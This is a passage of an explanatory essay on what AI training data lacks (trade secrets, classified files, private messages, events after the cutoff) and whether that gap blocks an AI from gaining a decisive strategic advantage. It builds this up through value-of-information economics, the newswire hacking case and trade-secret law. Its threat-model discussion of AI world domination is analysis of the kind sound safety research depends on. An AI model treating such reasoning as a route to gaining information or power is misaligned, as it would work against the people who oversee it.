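# Trade secrets, classified files and private messages: the information missing from AI training data

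## What language models are trained on and what is left out

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, one short piece at a time, what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model gets its command of language and knowledge of the world from its training corpus, a very large collection of text, code and other data. Most of the corpus is public text, meaning web pages, books, papers and open code that anyone can lawfully read, free or for a fee.

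Much of what people write down is not public. Companies keep formulas, price lists and plans secret, governments classify files, and nearly everyone sends messages meant for only one or two people. Firms and states often win or lose because of facts their rivals don't have, so people debating how powerful AI could become disagree about whether it matters that models are not trained on this material.

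### From corpus to weights

Most leading developers publish little about their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, publishes nearly everything, and *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built the corpus for its Olmo 3 models. The team started with 104 snapshots, up to the end of 2024, from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web maintained by a nonprofit foundation. The snapshots held 252.6 billion documents. The team used simple rules to remove spam, adult sites, pages with too little text or too much repetition, and anything not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Most of these were copies or near-copies of others, and removing them left 9.7 billion.

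The team then sorted the pages by topic and quality, and trained many tiny trial models to find the best mix of sources. The final mixture contained about 5.9 trillion tokens, which are pieces of text that are on average a little shorter than an English word. Web pages made up 76% of it, academic PDFs 14%, computer code 7% and Wikipedia 0.04%. Other developers follow a similar sequence. According to *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), the model's developers used Common Crawl up to October 2025 and had other language models score every document on qualities such as factual accuracy and information density, ending with 20.7 trillion tokens.

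Training turns this text into weights, the numbers inside a model that determine what it produces. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token. The training software compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts every weight slightly to make that token more likely. It repeats this over the whole corpus. This stage took about 45 days for the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights and was trained on 5.5 trillion tokens. That is more than 170 tokens per weight, so the model cannot store anything close to a full copy of the text. It retains mostly patterns, along with facts, and is most likely to retain facts that many documents repeat. Shorter stages follow, using selected mathematics, code and example conversations to make the model useful as an assistant. The developers then release the model, and its weights normally stay fixed.

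Commercial corpora differ from Olmo's mainly in containing more private material. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, lists Common Crawl and pages collected by OpenAI's own crawler (a program that visits and copies web pages). It also lists non-public material from partners, private datasets from unnamed third parties, text written by other AI models, and examples of office work that experienced professionals produced for training. OpenAI may also train on people's conversations with ChatGPT, depending on their privacy settings. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists similar sources, plus printed texts that Anthropic acquired. Anthropic uses customers' chats only if they send feedback or otherwise allow it. So a corpus is mostly public text with some licensed and donated private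 text, and outsiders cannot tell exactly how much is private.

### Getting new information into a finished model

There are three common ways to give a model information that is newer or more private than its training data without changing its weights. The simplest is to put a document into the model's context, the text it reads while working on a request, as a lawyer does by pasting a contract into a chat window. Because the weights do not change, the model won't have the contract in a new conversation unless someone supplies it again.

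Retrieval uses a search program to find the passages in a document collection that best match a question and paste them into the model's context. The model can therefore use collections far too large to fit there whole. Fine-tuning instead changes the model's weights by continuing its training on a smaller body of text, and these changes persist in all later use.

In *Where Should a Document Live*, Rakotonirina, Hardalov and colleagues (2026) compared ways of giving a small open model with 8 billion weights information from documents. They asked it questions about five sets of documents, including fictional patient records, company earnings reports and IBM's technical support notes. The model averaged 24.9 out of 100 when it saw only the question and 73.6 when it also had the right document in its context. Fine-tuning all the weights on questions and answers about the document gave 59.8,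 and a lighter method that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged gave 64.5.

Even the score of 24.9 overstates what the unaided model knows, because two of the five tests are multiple choice and a guess is sometimes right. It scored 2.9 on the earnings reports, where the answer is a number. Earnings reports are public, so the model's corpus may have included some of them. If it did, the model retained almost none of the figures in a usable form. An unaided model can know a fact of this kind only if the fact was in its corpus, and even that may well not be enough.

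Fine-tuning had other drawbacks in these experiments. Changing all the weights made the model worse at unrelated tasks, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Combining what the model had learned from separate documents also worked poorly. Averaging the add-ons for three retrieved documents, instead of using one, lowered the score on the support notes from 57.4 to 23.5. Placing more retrieved documents in the context did not cause a similar drop. The exact gaps would probably differ for a much larger model.

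Developers also have a practical reason to leave a model's weights unchanged. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026), a proposal for answering questions from proprietary documents, assumes that the model must not be updated after deployment, because private knowledge keeps changing while the model has to remain stable. The proposed method instead feeds the private knowledge in as a compact internal signal, which takes up less room than text.

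### What stays out

The written information that an unaided model lacks falls into four kinds.

The first category of missing information is trade secrets and internal company records. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is not generally known and that its holder takes reasonable steps to protect. AI companies' own training recipes are an example, since a rival would learn a lot from a full list of the datasets. OpenAI discloses that GPT-6 Astra was trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text, but does not identify the private datasets or give the proportions of the mixture. AIAL, a Dublin research lab that grades these disclosures, faults Anthropic in its assessment *Claude Opus 5* for describing its data only at a high level and naming no dataset except Common Crawl.

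Classified information is information a government restricts by law because its disclosure would damage national security. For example, a navy stores the patrol area of a submarine that carries nuclear missiles on a network that web crawlers cannot reach, and only a small number of people read it.

Private communications are the messages, emails and letters people write for particular readers, such as an exchange in which two founders agree on the lowest price they would accept for their company. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) excluded such text from their estimate of how much public writing remained for training. They thought developers were unlikely to use instant messages at scale, partly for legal reasons and partly because the messages are spread across platforms owned by competing companies. Conversations with chatbots are a partial exception, since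 the developer already holds them.

Public events that happen after the training cutoff, the date after which nothing entered the corpus, are missing even though nobody is hiding them. On June 12, 2026, Anthropic suspended access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, to comply with US export controls, and it restored access on July 1. Claude Opus 5 came out later that month with no knowledge of the episode in its weights. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the standing instructions that the model receives at the start of a conversation, describes the episode and adds that the model knows about it "only from this notice." The notice makes up for the gap in the weights, but only while it is in the model's context.

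Pages behind a paywall are public text, because anyone can pay to read them, but a corpus may lack them. OpenAI and Anthropic both state that their crawlers do not get around paywalls or passwords, but paywalled text can also reach the same corpora through Common Crawl. Some news sites send the full article to every visitor and rely on a script in the browser to hide it, so a crawler that doesn't run the script receives the full text. In November 2025, Alex Reisner reported in The Atlantic that Common Crawl's archive held millions of articles that readers normally have to pay for (PPC Land, *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*). Rich Skrenta, Common Crawl's executive director, replied that the article misrepresented how Common Crawl operates and falsely accused it of lying to publishers.

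Site owners can also restrict crawlers with a file called robots.txt, which lists what automated visitors may fetch, though compliance is voluntary. *Consent in Crisis*, by Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, tracked these files across 14,000 websites behind three widely used corpora. By April 2024, sites that completely blocked the crawler of at least one major AI or archiving organization accounted for 5 to 7% of all tokens, up from about 1% in mid-2023. Among the largest and best-maintained sites the share was 20 to 33%, and for news sites in that group it was close to 45%. These figures overstate what any single developer loses, because a site counts as closed even if it blocks only one organization. Blocking a crawler also doesn't remove copies it made earlier.

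Some private text gets into a corpus by accident. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, scanned Common Crawl for credentials that developers had left in the code of public web pages and found about 12,000 that still worked. According to *Position* (2025), a paper on privacy risks in language models, 63% of the secrets appeared on more than one page. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), a study of a large dataset of images and captions from the web, reports 168 validated résumés, some of which gave the person's address or citizenship.

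Developers try to filter out private material. For the PDFs in Olmo's corpus, Ettinger and colleagues considered whether each type of document was "intended for public dissemination." Their filter was meant to keep a conference paper that listed its authors' names and employers but remove a bank statement with the same details. It removed 4.9% of the PDFs it examined, but it relied on other models' guesses about what each document was, so some private material probably remains.

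Even if all the written material described above were available for training, the data would still lack know-how that nobody has written down, such as a machinist's feel for when a cutting tool is about to fail.

### The argument from missing information

The largest claims about what AI could do with its knowledge concern a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination."

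The technology needed for a decisive strategic advantage depends on the competition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, notes that a technology that would have let someone dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may be much harder than destruction, since whoever dominates may also have to be safe from every later attack. An AI system could therefore do terrible harm without ever having a decisive strategic advantage.

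There is an argument that an AI system could not gain such a lead from having read far more than any person or organization could.

1. Unaided, a model knows only what its training corpus contained.
2. Much of the information that decides contests between firms and between states is not in the corpus.
3. Nobody, the model included, can work that information out from what the corpus does contain.
4. The holders of the information will not give it to the model, and the model cannot obtain it in any other way.
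5. So breadth of reading alone does not yield a decisive strategic advantage.

"Unaided" here means without documents in context, retrieval or further fine-tuning. A model could gain information missing from its training corpus in any of these ways, so the argument requires the premise about access to conclude that the model will never know it. The argument also requires the premise about inference, because a secret gives little protection if a careful reader can reconstruct it from public text. The conclusion covers only an advantage that comes from reading. An AI system might still pull ahead through speed, large numbers of copies or better reasoning about facts that everybody has.

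The conclusion depends on all four premises, so each needs its own test, given below in turn.

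## What makes information decisive, and how much of it is private

The argument from missing information assumes that AI training data leaves out much of the information that decides contests between firms and between states. Testing this assumption requires a way to measure how much a fact is worth to someone making a decision. It also requires a rough estimate of how much of the world's data is private, because people often treat the amount of private data as proof of its importance.

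### The worth of a fact to someone who has to choose

Economists judge a fact by the choices it improves. The value of information is the expected payoff of the best choice made after learning the fact, minus the expected payoff of the best choice made without it. Holmstrom (2003), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty*, a set of lecture notes for an MIT economics course, defines it in a way that also covers unreliable information. In slightly different notation:

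Value of information = Σₛ P(s) · maxₐ E[u(a, θ) | s] − maxₐ E[u(a, θ)]

Here θ is the state of the world, which the chooser does not know, and u(a, θ) is the payoff from taking action a in that state. The signal s is whatever the chooser learns before acting, and P(s) is the probability of receiving it. E is an average over the possible states, weighted by how probable the chooser thinks they are. The chooser in the first half of the formula updates those probabilities after each possible signal, picks the best action for it, and averages the results. The chooser in the second half picks one action with no signal.

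Suppose an attacker will strike either a northern or a southern site, with equal chance, and a defender has enough troops to guard only one. The defender scores 1 for guarding the right site and 0 for guarding the wrong one. With no information, the defender can only guess and scores 0.5 on average. A defender who knows the target for certain scores 1, so this knowledge is worth 0.5.

A defender might instead have a scout who names the right site 80% of the time. The scout reports north correctly with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and mistakenly with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. When the report is north, the probability that the attack is going north is therefore 0.4 out of 0.5, or 80%, and the defender does best to follow the report. This raises the expected payoff from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 0.3. A scout who is right half the time would not raise it at all.

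The answer changes if the defender already has a good idea of the target. If other signs point to the north with 90% probability, guarding the north has an expected value of 0.9, and even certain knowledge adds only 0.1. The 80% scout adds nothing, because the north is still the likelier target, at about 69%, even when the scout reports south. The defender therefore guards the north regardless of the report. Likewise, if an outsider can already guess a secret confidently from public text, learning it is worth little, however carefully its owner protects it.

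The value of information can also be measured as the most someone should pay to learn a fact before making a decision. Sam Savage's *The Value of Information in War* (Probability Management, 2023) gives a simple example. There is a 10% chance of heavy rain, which would ruin a $500 suit, and an umbrella costs $25. Going without one costs $50 on average, so buying it makes sense. Someone who knew the weather for certain would buy an umbrella only if heavy rain was coming, at an average cost of $2.50. Knowing the weather is therefore worth $22.50.

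Ranking all facts by price only partly works. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* compares two departments of one organization that each want to learn something before making a decision. If the organization is indifferent to risk, the two pieces of information always rank in the same order by the price it would pay as by expected gain, but if it dislikes risk, the two rankings can differ. Under a related theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, included in Holmstrom's notes, everyone will rate one source at least as highly as another, whatever their payoffs, only if the second is equivalent to the first with random noise added. For any defender, a scout who is right 80% of the time is better than one who is right 70% of the time, but whether a scout who knows the place of an attack is better than one who knows the date depends on what the defender can do with each piece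 of information.

### What a decisive fact needs

A valuable fact can decide a contest only if it bears on a choice, rivals lack it, it is still true, and its holder can act on it.

A scout's report on which of two sites will be attacked is useless to a defender with enough troops for both, because it wouldn't change the defender's plan. Most true statements are useless to most people for the same reason. The full maintenance history of a rival's delivery vans is secret and accurate, but it probably wouldn't change any decision a company makes.

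Public text does worst on the condition that rivals lack the fact, because they can read it too. In a market, a fact that all traders know is already in the price. But a rival may never have looked for a public fact, or may have missed its importance. People who argue that AI is limited by missing information tend to overlook this possibility, and it is the one case where a system that has read nearly everything could have an advantage over people who have read a little.

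Facts also go out of date, sometimes because of the leak itself. If the attacker learns that the defender knows the target, the attacker can switch to the other site, and the defender is then worse off than before the leak for as long as they believe the old plan. A model's weights can be out of date in the same way, because they hold at best the plans that were current at the training cutoff.

Being able to act on a fact means having the troops, money or authority to use it in time, and also working out what it implies. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (Xu, 2026) gives an example in which a driver does worse by watching the road. The driver is thinking of changing lanes beside a truck that may be hiding a car about to cut in. There is such a car only 15% of the time overall, but 60% of the time when the truck brakes. An unsafe maneuver scores −1, a safe lane change scores 1 and staying in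 lane scores 0. A driver who cannot see the truck stays in lane. A driver who sees it brake but still puts the chance of a hidden car at 15% changes lanes, and scores −0.02 averaged over all occasions. A driver who realizes that the braking makes a hidden car more likely stays in lane and scores 0.

Holmstrom's formula assumes that the chooser draws the right conclusions from information and is free to ignore it, so information can never have a negative value. Xu's result seems to conflict with the formula because Xu's driver draws the wrong conclusions. A company would too if it gave an AI system its private files and got back confident misreadings of them.

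An opponent can exploit the same weakness. Savage's example is the army of rubber tanks that the Allies set up across the Channel from Calais in June 1944, under the real General George Patton. It helped convince the Germans that the landing in Normandy was a feint. The German commanders faced a version of the two-site problem, with a scout whom the Allies were deceiving. If decoys cut the scout's accuracy from 80% to 50%, the scout is no better than guessing. If they cut it to 30% and the defender still trusts the scout, the defender's payoff falls to 0.3, which is worse than guessing.

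### What stolen earnings releases were worth

People with advance knowledge don't usually publish their results, so we can rarely see what it is worth in practice. One large theft came close to being an experiment.

American companies typically send their earnings announcements to a newswire, a firm that distributes press releases, several hours before publication. Between 2010 and 2015, hackers based in Ukraine broke into the three largest newswires, copied unpublished releases and passed them to traders, who bought or sold the companies' shares before the news was public. The American stock market regulator, the SEC (2015), charged 32 people and firms and put the illegal profits at more than $100 million. In one case, on May 1, 2013, a company sent in a release that lowered its forecasts, and the newswire published it 36 minutes later. The traders started betting against the shares ten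 minutes after the release arrived and made $511,000.

These were initially SEC allegations. The defendants outside Ukraine later pleaded guilty or were found guilty, according to *Price Revelation from Insider Trading*, a 2019 draft study of the case by three finance researchers.

The published version is *Price revelation from insider trading* (Akey, Grégoire and Martineau, 2022). A company typically works with only one newswire, and the hackers had access to different newswires at different times. They were in Marketwired's systems from the start of 2010 to the end of 2013, in PR Newswire's on and off until 2012, and in Business Wire's for half of 2015. Whether they could read a company's results early therefore depended mostly on which newswire it used. This let the researchers compare announcements that the hackers could see with those they could not, about 44,000 in all.

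Shares normally jump overnight when a company beats analysts' forecasts and drop when it misses them. For announcements that the hackers could see, the overnight move was about 15% smaller for a surprise of the same size, because the traders had already moved the price part of the way. The reduction was as high as 50% for announcements that SEC documents identify as ones the ring traded on, according to the researchers' lecture slides, *Price Revelation from Insider Trades* (2026). Trading measures such as volume were higher in the afternoons, when the hackers usually had the releases, and showed no difference in the mornings, when they usually did not. Other differences between the companies would be unlikely to produce that pattern. The 15% estimate is not very precise, though. When the researchers put the earnings figures and the wording of the release into one calculation, the effect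 for the figures alone was borderline significant or not significant.

The thieves had far more information than they used. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of New Jersey, in *Nine People Charged In Largest Known Computer Hacking And Securities Fraud Scheme* (2015), they took about 150,000 releases and traded ahead of just over 800, making about $30 million. They used about one release in 190 and made roughly $37,500 from each. The true share used is higher, because the prosecutors' count covers only nine people and the hackers sold releases to more than 100 others. Even if ten times as many releases were used, about 95% of those stolen would have earned nothing.

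The traders' choice of releases fits the four properties fairly closely. They favored large companies with many analysts and low trading costs, where they could buy and sell in quantity, and releases in which the numbers and the wording pointed the same way, so that the right trade was obvious. They also had to finish trading within hours. All the releases they traded on became public the same evening or soon after, and a web crawler could have collected them from then on. A training corpus may well contain the same text that the hackers stole and the traders profited from, but that text is now useless for trading because everyone has it.

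Trading on the information also revealed some of it. Dealers responded to the unusual trading by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, and the 2019 draft reports signs that professional traders who had not seen the releases were trading in the same direction. That limits how much anyone can make from such a secret. The ring saw results from hundreds of companies early over five years, and its known profit was about $100 million. Investigators believe the real total was higher, but it would have to be enormously higher to suggest an advantage over all rivals combined.

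### How much text is private

Estimates of how much text exists are rough, though public text is easier to estimate than private text. In their 2024 study, Villalobos and colleagues put Common Crawl at 130 trillion tokens. They used Google's index to estimate that the indexed web, meaning the pages that search engines list, held about 250 billion pages. At about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token, that comes to some 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that allowed for the uncertainty in each number gave 510 trillion.

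For the whole web, the researchers instead estimated how much text internet users upload in a year, between 180 and 500 trillion tokens in 2024, and added up the years, scaling each by the number of users. The total, 3,100 trillion tokens, includes pages that search engines do not list, so some of it is not public text. They thought that developers could use only 10 to 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without making their models noticeably worse.

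The most detailed estimate of the amount of private text comes from a 2024 post on the blog Educating Silicon. It starts with about 350 billion emails a day and assumes 85% of them are spam. It then removes three quarters of the rest to avoid counting an email once for each recipient, which leaves about 11 billion a day. At 50 words per email and five years of mail in the average account, that comes to 1,200 trillion tokens. For instant messages, it assumes 100 billion sent each day, just under six words per message, and about three years of stored history, which comes to 650 trillion tokens.

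| Body of text | Estimate, trillion tokens | 95% range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100 to 260 | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130 to 2,100 | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Whole web | 3,100 | 1,900 to 5,200 | Villalobos and colleagues |
| Stored instant messages | 650 | none given | Educating Silicon |
| Stored email | 1,200 | none given | Educating Silicon |

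The email figure depends heavily on the assumed share of spam. The post quotes estimates from 50% to 85% and uses the highest. At 50%, the total would be more than three times as large, around 4,000 trillion tokens. Even so, stored email and messages together are roughly the size of the whole web, and no more than a few dozen times the size of Common Crawl. The gap is similar for computer code, where the post's guess is 20 trillion tokens of private code against 0.78 trillion of public code.

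Trask and Strahm (2025) give a much larger ratio in *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI*. They list the training corpora of ten well-known models. The largest, for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, had 30 trillion tokens, or about 180 terabytes. They found no larger corpus among 952 models for which the research group Epoch AI had a reported or estimated size. They compare this with the 180 to 200 zettabytes of data that the world has digitized. A zettabyte is a billion terabytes, so by these numbers the world's data is about a billion times the size of the largest corpus, a thousand times the ratio in the title.

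The training corpus for JoyAI-LLM Flash (2026) is in the same range, at about 124 terabytes by Trask and Strahm's rate of 6 terabytes per trillion tokens.

In *No, AI hasn't run out of data*, OpenMined, a nonprofit that works on ways to use data without exposing it, estimates that AI has so far used less than 0.01% of all data. It argues that the rest comes from the world's people, companies and governments, and that progress now depends on getting access to it.

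### Why volume is a poor guide to importance

Almost none of the 180 zettabytes is writing. At 6 terabytes per trillion tokens, all the email and messages in the table would take up about 11,000 terabytes, or around one part in 16 million of the total. Adding the whole web raises that to only about one part in six million. Even if these estimates are a hundred times too low, text is a tiny fraction of the total, and the rest must be data such as video, photographs, sensor readings, automatic logs and copies of all of these. A minute of ordinary online video takes more storage than the text of several novels. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2018 estimate of 33 zettabytes a year that explicitly includes data "created, captured, or replicated", so each copy counts separately. Neither that estimate nor Trask and Strahm's is broken down by type. Trask and Strahm also call the whole amount private,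 although it presumably includes a great deal of public video.

They have a better argument than size, which is that hospitals, banks and factories depend on their own records and so keep checking them. This makes the data more accurate than what a crawler finds on the web, and even a small part of it could be very useful. The argument is plausible, and for training it may be right. A model learns general skills from large numbers of examples, so millions of health records could make it better at medicine. Developers may also need new sources of this kind. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that, if past trends continued, models would be trained on all the usable public text at some point between 2026 and 2032.

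A contest between two rivals, by contrast, can depend on one fact that no number of similar examples would reveal. From a million records of past attacks, a defender might learn that attackers prefer the north, but not where this attacker will go on Thursday if the attacker has deliberately chosen at random.

In the two-site example the decisive fact, north or south, is a single bit. The 80% scout supplies only about 0.28 of a bit by the standard measure, yet provides 60% of the value of certain knowledge. The number of bits also doesn't measure the stakes. The same bit may be worth a few thousand dollars if the sites are warehouses, and more than any company if they are cities. Economic value coincides with the information theorist's measure in one special case, which few generals or executives face. Xu shows that the two match when the chooser's task is to state probabilities and the penalty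 is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happens.

Most private text has no bearing on any contest. The Educating Silicon estimate covers messages that average under six words, and its email total already excludes the 85% discarded as spam. The remaining email will still be mostly receipts, meeting invitations and family news. In the newswire theft, the hackers went straight to a store of confidential business news and still seem to have left most of it unused. A random sample of the world's email would surely contain a much smaller share of useful information. The number of documents a government classifies may likewise overstate how much decisive information it holds.

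Private text can be important even though so much of it is trivial. Educating Silicon leaves private documents and corporate memos out of its total because they are small next to email, which is reasonable for a token count. But that category includes strategy papers, bid limits and product plans, which are among the most likely places to find a fact that would change what a competitor does. For example, a ten-word message could state the lowest price that two founders have agreed to accept for their company. The message is too short to affect any of the estimates above, but a buyer who read it before the negotiations could save millions.

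## Trade secrets and internal company records

Strategy papers, bid limits and product plans are a small part of the records that companies keep private. The law protects some of these records as trade secrets, and the rest stay private because they are on company computers that outsiders cannot reach. How much a model loses by not having read them depends on what they contain, how long they stay secret and what the task is, since helping a company beat its rivals takes different information from doing its ordinary work.

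### The legal tests

The main federal trade secrets law in the United States is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It covers almost any business, financial or technical information, provided the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. The information must also have economic value because people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. The EU's trade secrets directive, also from 2016, similarly requires that the information is secret, that it has commercial value because it is secret, and that the person who lawfully controls it has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

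The steps that help persuade a court that information is a trade secret, such as passwords, restricted folders and confidentiality agreements, also tend to keep out web crawlers. A price list that a company leaves on an open web page is probably not a trade secret, and it may well end up in a training corpus. But a careless employee can still expose a secret without anyone noticing, as with the working passwords that turned up in Common Crawl.

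Under the directive, a combination of information can be secret even if each part is public. For example, a manufacturer might have picked its 40 suppliers after years of trying others, and all 40 might be listed in trade directories. A model's training data could describe all 40 companies without including the manufacturer's list.

Neither law gives the owner a monopoly. A rival may lawfully discover the secret independently, or buy the product and take it apart to see how it works. Using an AI system to work out the secret from public text would seem to be lawful too. If AI systems made this easy enough, a court might conclude that the information was readily ascertainable and no longer a trade secret.

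A patent requires the inventor to publish a description detailed enough for a skilled person to reproduce the invention. In return, the inventor can stop others from using it, normally until 20 years after filing. Patent offices usually publish applications 18 months after filing. Trade secret protection has no expiry date, but it ends once the information becomes generally known. *The Choice between Formal and Informal Intellectual Property* (Hall, Helmers and colleagues, 2012), a review of the economic literature, focuses on the trade-off between secrecy and patenting with disclosure.

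Secrecy makes the most sense when rivals cannot learn the invention from the finished product. A better way of cooling steel is used inside the mill, so a company that patented it might never find out that a competitor was using it. Much valuable information, such as a customer list, cannot be patented.

### How firms rank secrecy and patents

For *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (2000), Cohen, Nelson and Walsh sent questionnaires in 1994 to the managers of 3,240 industrial research laboratories in American manufacturing. They received 1,478 replies, a response rate of 54% after they excluded laboratories that should not have been in the sample. They analyzed the 1,165 replies from firms with at least $5 million in sales or business units of at least 20 people. Each manager estimated the share of the laboratory's recent innovations for which each of several methods, including secrecy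 and patents, had effectively protected the firm's competitive advantage.

On average, the managers judged secrecy effective for about 51% of new products and patents for about 35%. For new manufacturing processes, the figures were about 51% and 23%. They rated lead time (reaching the market before rivals) about as effective as secrecy for products, at 53%. Firms often used several methods for one innovation. Chemical companies, for example, sometimes patent some elements of an invention and keep others secret, so a model trained on the patent still lacks part of the invention.

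These percentages count innovations without weighting them by value. Cohen and colleagues point out that a method might protect only a tenth of a firm's innovations but 90% of their total value. They also found that firms tended to rely on lead time in the same industries where they relied on their own factories, sales forces and service. An outsider who learned a secret formula in such an industry would still lack most of what its owner used to make money from it.

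More recent figures come from a survey that the US Census Bureau sent to more than 40,000 businesses each year. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2025), in *Innovation, Patenting and Appropriability*, combined the responses from 2008 to 2015. After weighting the answers to represent all American nonfarm businesses with at least five employees, they found that 14% considered trade secrets at least somewhat important, compared with 5% for utility patents, the ordinary patents on how something works. In the unweighted sample, where far more of the companies do research, the figures were 52% and 35%.

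| Industry | Trade secrets important | Utility patents important |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences and drugs | 63% | 53% |
| Information technology | 38% | 15% |
| Other manufacturing | 31% | 13% |
| Retail | 15% | 5% |
| All other industries | 9% | 2% |

Trade secrets rank ahead of patents in every industry in the table, which gives the weighted figures. The proportional gap is smallest in life sciences, probably because a competitor can analyze a drug once it is on sale.

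In the survey, 86% of businesses consider trade secrets unimportant, though nearly all of them would object to a rival reading their files. Most are small firms that do no research, and a restaurant owner who reads "trade secrets" on a government form probably thinks of recipes, not the payroll. The survey therefore measures something narrower than the private information companies hold. It also leaves out lead time, so its results cannot be fully compared with those from 1994.

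### Formulas and ordinary records

People usually think of trade secrets as formulas and manufacturing processes, which are few and short and can stay useful for decades. Far more company information consists of ordinary records such as prices, customer files, computer code and notes on failed experiments. The EU directive's preamble gives information on customers and suppliers, business plans and market research as examples of what it protects, although it excludes trivial information.

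Prices and customer files can decide a competition between companies, but usually a small one. A supplier that knows a competitor will bid $940,000 for a contract can bid $935,000 and win. After the customer signs, that knowledge is of little help in winning the next contract. The records a salesperson would most like to see, such as when each customer's current contract ends, also go out of date within months.

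Code is different because there is so much of it and most of it has little value to competitors. A bank's program for printing statements does the same job as any other bank's, so a rival would gain almost nothing by copying it, and would first have to separate it from the systems around it. But an engineer or AI system has to read that program to change it. A great deal of other private information also gives no advantage over rivals, but anyone doing the company's work needs it.

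Records of failed experiments are probably the most undervalued category. The official comment on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that most US states have adopted, recognizes that proof that a process does not work can be very valuable to a competitor. Suppose a company has ten candidate recipes, knows that exactly one works, and pays $1 million to test each. Testing them in random order would take 5.5 tests on average to find the right one. If the company stole the correct recipe, it would need only one test to confirm it, saving $4.5 million. If it instead stole a list of five recipes that a rival had tried without success, it would need three tests on average, saving $2.5 million. Each known failure saves $500,000 on average, so a list of all nine would save as much as the correct recipe.

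Journals and patents mostly describe things that worked, so the public text used to train models covers many successes and few of the failed attempts that came before them. This gap probably matters more for research than any single missing formula.

### How long secrets last

The stolen earnings releases lost their value within hours, while Coca-Cola has protected its formula for more than a century. Secrets about industrial technology generally last longer than the releases did, but not nearly as long as the formula. In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published what appears to have been the first systematic study of how fast such secrets leak, using data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. Detailed information about how the product or process worked generally leaked within about a year.

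This seems hard to reconcile with what managers told Cohen and colleagues, that secrecy effectively protected half of their innovations. The most likely explanation is that a secret can be worth keeping even if it doesn't last long. A company with a year's head start can sign up customers, reduce its costs and begin work on the next version before anyone copies the first. Secrecy before the launch is also one way a company gets that head start.

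Mansfield's figure is an average, so some processes in the study may have stayed secret for many years. The firms supplied their data before email and the web were widely used. Copying files is much easier now, but companies also have better tools for detecting it. It is unclear which effect is larger.

Company know-how can leak without theft. *The Sources of Innovation* (von Hippel, 1988) describes engineers who need specialized know-how that nobody has published. Developing it themselves would be slow and expensive, so they have good reason to ask colleagues in the profession. The people most likely to know are often engineers at competing firms that make similar products.

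Information that leaks this way reaches rivals but not the public. An engineer who learns a competitor's furnace settings over the phone has no reason to post them online. So everyone in an industry may know something that no web page contains. A model trained on public text would lack that information, so it would be worse at the industry's work, even though the information would no longer give any one firm an advantage.

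### The secrets of AI laboratories

AI companies are a useful current case, because they guard their training methods closely and outsiders can test the resulting products. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to the models. The time that open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed models roughly measures how long a leading laboratory keeps its lead.

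In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used an index that combines many tests to calculate how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. For earlier models, the lag at release ranged from 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek-R1.

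On Epoch AI's index, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap is larger in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an analysis by Alexander Barry that Epoch AI published in October 2026, put the Chinese model GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated a lag of four to seven months for the previous version, GLM-5.2, and had measured six to ten months for earlier open models.

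These figures probably understate the lead. As Raschka notes, laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they had not released. Public test scores may also overstate the abilities of open models, because developers can train on the tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on nine public tests and eight private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see. It estimates that open models are about four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

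Even ten months is shorter than the year or so that Mansfield found for industrial technology. The followers may be so close for any or all of three reasons.

Leaks are the obvious explanation. Researchers move between laboratories and talk to each other, much like von Hippel's engineers, and a training method is easier to take elsewhere than a factory. But a leaked method would still take time to use. The main training stage for the larger Olmo 3 model took about 45 days, and that model is small by current standards. Moonshot matched Claude Fable 5.1 within 64 days of its release, so most of the work must have been under way before Moonshot could have learned much from that model. If leaks helped, they were probably about earlier models or general methods.

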